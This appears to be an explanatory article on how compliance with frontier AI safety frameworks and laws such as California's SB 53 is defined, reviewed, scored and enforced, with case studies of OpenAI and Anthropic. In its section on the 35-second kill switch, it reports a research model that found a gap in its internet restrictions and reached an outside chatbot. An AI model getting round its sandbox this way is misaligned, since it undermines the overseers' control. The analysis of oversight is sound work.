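# Measuring compliance with AI safety protocols and how well they are enforced

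## What compliance with an AI safety protocol means

An AI safety protocol is a written rule that an AI developer sets for itself, or that a law imposes on it, to limit severe harm from its systems. Compliance means doing what the protocol says. Most protocols concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. The harms include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A typical protocol commits the company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and to add safeguards or hold the model back if the tests find any.

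It is hard for outsiders to know whether the company did so. Few people besides the engineers who ran the tests know whether they tested the final version of the model or an earlier one, and whether the safeguards went in before launch or a week later. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who implement a company's safety rules and essentially everyone else, possibly including senior management and the board. A chief executive who says in good faith that the company kept to its protocol can therefore be wrong. Customers, governments and rival developers are even less able to tell. Rivals have a particular reason to care, because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so an unnoticed breach at one company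 can loosen the limits at another.

### Kinds of protocol

AI companies write many of these protocols themselves. A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes the risks it assesses, the thresholds at which it acts and the safeguards it then applies. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic's included a promise to commission outside reviews of its compliance. Without legal force, a framework binds a company mainly through the risk to its reputation.

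Companies have also made pledges to governments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the White House that included testing the security of their systems before release and sharing information about managing risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) followed on 21 May 2024, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, which in practice meant promising to write a company protocol. They also agreed to name the thresholds at which they would regard a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep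 its risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

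The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it is meant to help them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Homewood and colleagues' summary, the code's third draft recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks. Such an assessment is a company's forecast of its own behaviour, so an outsider would still want to check afterwards whether the company followed its framework.

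Statutes are the remaining kind, and California's was the first in the United States to cover frontier developers broadly.

### How California made company frameworks binding

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Legislators attached a legal duty to these existing frameworks and did not write a technical standard of their own.

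Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable for a civil penalty, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. If a company's framework promises a particular test before every release, the company breaks the law by skipping that test, even though SB 53 does not mention it.

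Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the means to verify their claims. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the risks of using models inside the company. The drawback of this approach is that two companies can owe very different duties under the same law, because the statute does not set the level of any threshold. A company that makes precise promises is also more exposed to findings of breach than one that writes vaguely. Companies may loosen their promises, but if the change is material, they must publish the new text and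 a justification within 30 days.

Other duties concern information. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

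SB 53 covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework, and the penalty section refers only to them.

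SB 53 also covers a narrow set of risks. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without having a policy on other harms, such as biased hiring tools.

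Whether the law covers a developer depends partly on figures that the developer knows best. According to AGORA's copy, the act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same template, and the EU has rules of its own.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start |
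|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same core duties, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | 1 January 2027 |
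| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | Same core duties, a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that may pose systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content; for systemic-risk models, measures against large-scale harm | AI Office enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

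New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text closely follows California's, with small differences. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. The additional detail could give outsiders more to test when they check compliance.

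Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (National Law Review, 2026) and is the only one of the three states to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together form a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. No federal statute overrides these laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive.

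In the EU, the core duties come from the AI Act rather than from a text the company chooses. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

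People who ask whether a safety protocol "works" may be asking whether it is adequate (meaning that it would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it), whether the company follows it, whether following it reduces harm in the world, or whether anyone punishes a breach.

The example of an invented company, Halden, shows how judgements about compliance can differ. Halden's framework requires a team to test each new model's knowledge of dangerous biology before release. If the model scores above 60 per cent, Halden will not release it until filters block the dangerous answers. The head of security must sign the test result before launch.

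In spring, Halden runs the tests, the model scores 45 per cent, the head of security signs off, and Halden releases the model. Halden has complied with the protocol. But the tests consist of textbook questions and don't cover the laboratory work, so a model that scores 45 per cent might still be able to talk a novice through that work. The protocol is inadequate, and checking whether Halden followed it would not reveal this.

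In autumn Halden is in a hurry and launches its next model on a Tuesday, before the tests finish on the Friday. The head of security backdates the signature. The model scores 40 per cent, which is a pass. Halden has plainly breached the protocol, though this may have made nobody less safe, since the model would also have passed if the tests had finished on time. Nobody outside the company hears of the breach and no penalty follows. Halden's record would look clean to anyone judging it by penalties, and perhaps also to anyone judging it by harm.

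Suppose Halden then writes a better test, follows it exactly and blocks the dangerous answers. Harm might still not fall if the people who wanted those answers can get them from another company's model. Measuring the protocol's effect would mean comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and there is very little data on rare catastrophes to compare. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as partly intended to generate the missing evidence about risks so that later policy can use it.

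Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between the first two questions: a compliance review assesses whether a company adheres to its framework, and an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Compliance and adequacy affect each other. If a company faces consequences for breaching its framework but not for promising too little, it has some reason to promise less. A high compliance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether companies are careful or their frameworks are undemanding.

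### From duty to consequence

Checking compliance requires five things, each dependent on the one before: a duty, a test of whether the company met it, evidence to apply the test to, a finding, and a consequence.

Compliance with California's 30-day rule for changes to a framework is fairly easy to check. A company must publish a material modification, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, and the Attorney General can sue if the company is late. An outsider can use archived copies of the company's website to see when the new text appeared. However, the 30 days start when the company makes the change, which may be the day of an internal decision that no website records. The parties may also disagree about whether the change was material.

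Compliance with most duties is hard to judge. A promise to protect model weights "appropriately" has no clear test, because two competent reviewers could inspect the same server room and disagree. A promise to run a given evaluation before every release has a clear test, but the evidence is on the company's own machines. Audit findings can also be ambiguous. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" and lists any material deviations, so a company could pass despite some listed breaches. Even a sound finding changes little unless it reaches someone able and willing to act on it.

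The finding can also be wrong. A reviewer may find compliance where there was a breach (a false pass) or a breach where the company complied (a false finding of breach). Homewood and colleagues warn that inaccurate reviews could create a false sense of security or damage a company's reputation, which are roughly the respective harms of these two errors.

With the same evidence, a reviewer who misses fewer breaches will usually make more false accusations, and vice versa. Treating every missing record as a breach will catch more skipped tests, but it will also lead the reviewer to accuse companies that ran the tests and filed the paperwork badly. A reviewer who instead accepts a manager's word in place of the record will rarely accuse anyone unfairly, but would have passed Halden's autumn release. Better evidence, such as computer logs that show when a test ran, can reduce both errors.

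False accusations are also more likely to be discovered than false passes. A company that a reviewer has wrongly accused usually knows it, and has the motive and the records to object. After a false pass, most of the people who know about the breach work for the company that benefits from the error. The pass stays on record unless one of them speaks up, or an accident or a later inspection exposes the breach. Any tally of known mistakes is therefore likely to undercount false passes.

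## Turning a written protocol into requirements that can be checked

Before a reviewer can judge whether a company followed its framework, someone has to decide what counts as following it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A reviewer can grade the company against the framework's sentences as written, translate them into a list of controls that the company either has or lacks, or translate them into processes and grade how mature each process is. With each method, reviewers find some breaches that they would miss with the others.

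### Grades, controls and maturity levels

Grading a protocol's commitments as written takes the least work. The reviewer takes a commitment, such as getting internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities, and marks it as passed or failed, or as fully, partly or not met. Readers can match every grade to a sentence the company published. The method works when a company has done nothing, but it works badly when the company has done something, because one reviewer might accept a single email to a friendly professor as external feedback and another might not. Homewood and colleagues warn that if the wording is loose enough, the review can become box-ticking, or the reviewer may have to report that there is too little information to decide.

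A control is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk. To build a list of controls, the company (or a firm it hires) writes down the outcome each commitment should secure, then the concrete measures that should secure it. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the outcome is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. The five controls are two staff members assigned to monitor the safety case, an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of the threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and answers yes or no for each.

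A reviewer can detect a skipped quarterly review with a yes-or-no question, but only by testing that control. A reviewer who tests two of the five controls at random has only a 40 per cent chance of picking it. Even if all five pass, the safety case may be inaccurate, because staff can hold every meeting and still overlook a flaw in the argument. The review also misses any commitment that nobody turned into a control, so the reviewer should compare the list of controls with the framework before testing.

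Maturity grading rates a company's process on a scale, typically of five levels. The usual target is the third, where the company has fully defined the process and follows it consistently. Homewood and colleagues apply the scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the first level, a company makes few or no forecasts. At the second, it makes them repeatedly, perhaps quarterly, and managers take some account of them. At the third, managers make full use of the forecasts in their decisions. At the fifth, the forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, on measures that the reviewer can recalculate. The scale exposes a failure that a control list can miss, where a company produces forecasts that nobody uses. It is less suited to judging single events, because a company that tested nine models carefully and rushed the tenth might still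 reach the target level. It is also expensive to set up, and reviewers seldom use it to assess compliance.

Whether a reviewer catches a breach can depend on how the control is written. Halden, the invented company from the previous section, launched a model before its biology tests finished and backdated the signature. A reviewer grading the protocol's text as it stands would find a signature and probably pass the launch, as would a reviewer using a control that requires only a signature. A control that compares the launch time with the time the testing software recorded its last result would catch the breach.

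### A worked example

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says, "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations." Scalable Evaluations are automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that recommends what to do next. The table restates the quoted sentence as a requirement that can be checked.

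| Part | Checkable requirement | What the framework's main text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI plans a release, or an internal rollout of a major new agent, that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | This definition; the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases |
| Pass condition | Every test on a list dated before testing began has finished on the exact version for release, and the group has the results | The duty to test and report, without a list of tests |
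| Evidence | Test logs with finishing times and a digital fingerprint of the model; the release log; the dated report | A promise to document the reports and the group's decisions |
| Responsible person | A named manager who signs that the list is complete | A group that reviews the results |
| Deadline | Before the first customer gets access or, for an internal agent, the first employee outside the testing team | "Prior to deployment" |

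Much of the middle column is new, and a company could fairly object to some of it. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, that infrastructure problems had limited it to 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications. A reviewer applying the original sentence would probably accept that the model underwent the suite. OpenAI would fail the restated requirement unless the list had specified 34 challenges in advance. But the missing six probably made no difference to safety, since the model scored 90 per cent on the rest and OpenAI applied its safeguards for high cyber capability anyway. A sensible control would allow exceptions if a named person signs them, with reasons, before release.

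The restated requirement also has a gap that better logs can't close. If the Safety Advisory Group decides that the framework doesn't cover a model, the requirement to test it doesn't apply. A reviewer would need a list of every release, including those the group ruled out, and would have to check some of those rulings.

### Vague promises and measurable ones

Some commitments cannot be turned into requirements that can be checked. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, OpenAI says that it evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient, and that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its conclusions. OpenAI keeps to that second statement whether or not the group reviews anything. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's capabilities if it deems that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available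 and feasible". In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands and which it merely encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion in their title. The framework does contain unconditional duties, such as having safeguards in place before releasing a highly capable model. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, so outsiders have no independent standard for checking whether the duty has been met.

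Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 framework, for example, that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. If it had instead named the conditions under which it must consult an external expert, a reviewer could look for cases where those conditions held but Anthropic didn't consult one.

OpenAI's *Control Room* also promises that a central system can halt a model's output in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A reviewer with access could test this by stopping a sample of jobs and timing how long each takes to halt. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent results of this kind.

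However, the 35 seconds cover only the last step of an emergency. They begin when the system receives the instruction to stop, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In September 2026, before the system was announced, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring software raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

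OpenAI had already set time limits for the earlier steps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. If the September run fell under that rule, leaving it running for two and a half hours was a breach unless someone had cleared the alert in time. Together the limits allow roughly an hour from concern to halt. The 35-second shutdown is about one per cent of that hour, so a reviewer who timed only the shutdown would miss nearly all of the delay.

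### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework under California's SB 53 concerned what triggers a safeguard. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework's requirements include safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 10 February 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

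OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. In the system card, it had called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant that a model needs them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company should clarify unclear rules before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

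The disputed passage is a table row in the Preparedness Framework with separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both high cyber skill and long-range autonomy might get around the restrictions and monitoring that keep it under control. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" with no condition about autonomy, so the Midas Project is right going by that column's wording alone.

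OpenAI's best argument is the column's heading, which describes the safeguards as risk-specific. Safeguards against misalignment clearly address only one risk in the row, the one involving long-range autonomy. If a model isn't capable of long-range autonomy, that risk does not arise and the safeguard has no purpose.

Other parts of the framework make this reading harder to accept. OpenAI lists arguments that a safeguards report could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. A company would have little need to argue this in the report if lack of autonomy exempted it from the safeguards. The point isn't conclusive, because the list is only illustrative and long-range autonomy is narrower than autonomy. The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model reaches High in any tracked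 category, but this could mean either every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the April 2025 text, appeared ten months before the dispute, when no one had a stake in the answer. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualifies this with "probably". The Midas Project's reading is the better one, but the text was unclear enough that a careful reader hedged.

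Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, an outsider could not have confirmed that it complied. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, yet it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. In cybersecurity, by contrast, it rated the model High because it could not rule that level out, even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached it. If the requirement had applied, OpenAI would probably have failed it, because by its own account its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a safeguards report. It might still have argued that its internal use was not "large-scale", a term the framework's main text does not define.

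No public ruling on the dispute is known. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

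A similar dispute today might begin with the question of which document is binding. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) described the Preparedness Framework in July as a voluntary commitment, although the Midas Project's complaint in February depended on the framework being enforceable.

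Anthropic faced a similar problem that month and handled it differently. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a written case on misalignment risks once a model crossed a threshold for doing AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated in its public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Outsiders therefore no longer had to settle whether a report was due, though they could still criticise the one published.

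### When a company changes the standard

A company can raise its compliance rate without changing its conduct by weakening its own framework. Suppose a company meets 18 of the 20 duties in its framework, a rate of 90 per cent. If the next version drops the two duties it missed, the rate becomes 100 per cent.

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. The new version extended the interval to six months, so the same round would have met it with almost three months to spare. Anthropic's reason was that a tight deadline leads to rushed and worse testing, and it thought the extra days had improved the results. That may well be true, and if so, the looser rule was also better. But a reader who saw only a clean record under the new version would not know that the company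 had moved the deadline.

In the same review, Anthropic reported that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It promised to track gaps in the techniques, and noted in the rewritten policy that its methods could not yet support confident predictions about the margin. Without this voluntary disclosure, outsiders would have had little chance of finding either lapse.

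Revisions have since become more frequent. Anthropic put version 3.0, a complete rewrite, into effect on 24 February 2026, and by 26 May versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 had followed. A reviewer covering the first half of 2026 would have had to apply five versions, including the one in force in January. Anthropic's log has marked-up comparisons for the three smaller updates but not for the rewrite, where it is hardest to trace each duty from the old text to the new.

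Some of these revisions make the protocol stricter, and others may loosen it. Version 3.2 added duties, including regular briefings for the trust that oversees Anthropic, and let that trust request external review of the company's risk reports. More duties create more chances to fail, so a stricter protocol can also lower a company's compliance rate. Version 3.1 clarified a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Some readers had thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant change, but doubling overall progress is probably harder than doubling productivity, since progress also depends on computing power. A model would therefore probably trigger the associated duties later.

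Such wording matters especially in promises to stop work. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic also stated that it may pause development even where the policy doesn't require a pause. A reviewer can't count that freedom as a duty, because Anthropic would comply whether it paused or not. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, because it reasons that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. To lower them, it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

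OpenAI's firmest promise is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security. Some Astra training and testing that already met its new security standards apparently continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold and described the safeguards required.

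Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what triggers the duty to halt. If a serious possibility is enough, as it was for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber rating, a partial pause in August did not satisfy that duty unless OpenAI had already specified the safeguards. If only a formal finding counts, the duty may have ended on the day it began. Specifying the safeguards would not have been enough to comply, because the framework elsewhere requires that a Critical model's safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development. A reviewer would therefore also have to check whether the safeguards were in place and working.

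A compliance rate therefore means little without the protocol version and dates it covers, and the number of duties added or removed since the last measurement. A reviewer can learn more by applying the old and new versions to the same records. Anthropic's late test round would fail under the first version and pass under the second, and reporting both results would show that only the standard had changed.

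SB 53 helps with this comparison because it requires a company to publish any materially changed text, along with its justification, within 30 days. But a company could adopt a looser rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and publish the new text on 30 March. For the 20 days in between, outsiders would be checking the release against a text that the company no longer used.

The 30-day rule is harder to apply to clarifications. If OpenAI's note about "in conjunction with" changed what its framework required, it was arguably a material modification, which called for a revised text and a justification. OpenAI owed neither if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. A regulator would have to decide who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex before applying the rule to the note.

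## Scoring companies from what they publish

People without access to a company's records can still compare what it promised with what it has published. Researchers who do this for many companies usually produce a scorecard that gives each company a mark. They choose criteria, split each criterion into indicators narrow enough to judge, gather documents, have raters mark every company on every indicator, and then weight the marks and add them up. A choice at any of these steps can raise or lower a company's mark even if the company does nothing differently.

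### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the seven companies that made the July 2023 pledges and the nine that signed later. It scores them against the eight commitments, split into 30 indicators taken from the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and runs a programme to detect insider threats.

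The researchers read blog posts, research papers, policies and model documentation the companies had released by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. They had to support each score with a source and a quotation.

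The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Securing model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, but the detailed results give 23 per cent. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a score of zero in the abstract's figure and all three points in the detailed results. The overall average of 53 per cent includes those three points, so 23 per cent is the figure consistent with the rest of the study.

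A zero meant only that the researchers had found too little public evidence, so neither figure shows that most companies leave their weights unprotected. A company could score zero because it broke its promise, because it kept the promise without publicising it, or because the search missed its documents. Secrecy can also be prudent, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

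A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the company had promised to publish what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting, which covers seven of the 30 indicators, required this. If a company has published no report on its safety tests, that is close to proof that it broke the commitment. Apple got six of its 26 zeros on that commitment. It could in principle have kept the promises behind the other 20 without publishing evidence, so its true rate of compliance could be anywhere from 13 to 80 per cent. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off.

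Companies gained points for duties that didn't apply to them. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark, yet each received all four points for watermarking, which made up 13 percentage points of its score. Leaving out those four indicators would cut the score of a company with 13 of 30 points (43 per cent) to 9 of 26 (35 per cent).

The raters were also generous when a company's conduct was mixed. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

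The two raters agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6 per cent. If both had marked at random, giving a 1 about 53 per cent of the time as in the final scores, they would still have agreed on about half. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is roughly (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

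All the authors then discussed the 117 disputed marks and settled on a final one for each. There were about seven disputes per company, yet the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only one point, as do those of Google and Microsoft. Different raters could easily have reversed the order within either pair.

### How weights change a ranking

Wang and colleagues counted every indicator equally in their overall scores, which is itself a choice of weights. The general formula for a weighted score is:

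S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are a company's marks on the n indicators, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. If all the weights are equal, S is the ordinary average, so a duty the scorer splits into many indicators counts for more than a duty with few, whether or not it matters more.

Suppose duty A, reporting publicly on models, has eight indicators and duty B, securing model weights, has two. Company X meets all eight indicators for A and neither for B. Company Y meets four for A and both for B.

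| Method | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average the ten indicators | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Average within each duty, then across duties | (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50% | (50% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 75% |

On the same evidence, X scores higher if we average indicators, and Y scores higher if we average duties. If a is duty A's share of the total weight, X scores a and Y scores a/2 + (1 − a), so X leads only when a is more than two-thirds. Averaging indicators gives duty A four-fifths of the weight, while averaging duties gives it half.

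The same reversal occurs in the White House study. Google beats Microsoft by 77 to 73 per cent when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74 to 72 per cent when every commitment does. Microsoft did better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a commitment with only two indicators, while Google did better on public reporting, which has seven. The number of indicators reflects how much the White House wrote about each topic and how the researchers divided the text, so it is a poor guide to importance. A scorer can calculate the ranking both ways and treat companies that swap places as tied.

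Any weighted average also lets a company make up for failing one duty by doing well on another. Company X could leave its model weights unguarded and still score 80 per cent. Under SB 53, keeping other promises does not excuse a breach. A list of the duties a company failed is more useful than its average for judging compliance.

### Grading the twelve frameworks

Safety frameworks can also be scored on their text alone, without checking whether anyone follows them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did this for twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026). The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the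 whole process.

Stelling and colleagues use a grading rubric, a written description of what earns each mark, with seven levels from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the matter, 25 per cent if it addresses it "partially" and 50 per cent if it does so "moderately". The seven levels capture more than a yes or no would, but the boundaries between them are less sharp, as the researchers acknowledge. Firm promises earn more than optional ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

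The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. No framework stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both probability and severity, and none included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated, using the same weights, that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the highest-scoring existing provision on each of the 65 criteria. The largest gap was in governance, where this combined framework would score 75 per cent against a median of 20. Companies can borrow governance measures such as board risk committees and internal audits from older industries. In risk analysis the combined framework would score only 39 per cent, possibly because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the criteria.

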